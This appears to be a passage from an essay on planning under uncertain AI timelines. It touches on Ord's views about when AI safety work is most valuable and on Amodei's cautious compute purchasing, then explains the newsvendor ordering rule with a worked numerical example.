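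The comparison leaves out some things that Ord also considers. Work on AI safety may be worth more now because few people do it yet, and he thinks this sometimes outweighs the chance of finishing too late. A later arrival would also come in a different world, which by 2035 could have different leading companies, a stronger Chinese chip industry and a public much angrier about lost jobs. Plans that depend on who is in charge today would then be worth less.

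Anthropic faces the same problem when it buys computing power. Amodei told Patel that the company has to order it a year or two before knowing what customers will buy. Revenue had been growing tenfold each year, but if he ordered enough computing power for that to continue and the growth came a year late, the company would go bankrupt. So he orders less than he would if he acted on his hunch about AI.

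A standard result in operations research gives the best amount to order when mistakes in one direction cost more than mistakes in the other. If each unit ordered in excess costs c and each unit of unmet demand costs u, the buyer should order up to the point where demand has a probability of

u / (u + c)

of being lower. If excess costs nine times as much as a shortfall, he should order only the 10th percentile of demand. With a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 40, that is 49 units. A buyer who believes the standard deviation is 20 will order 74, half as much again as he should, even though his central forecast is exactly right.
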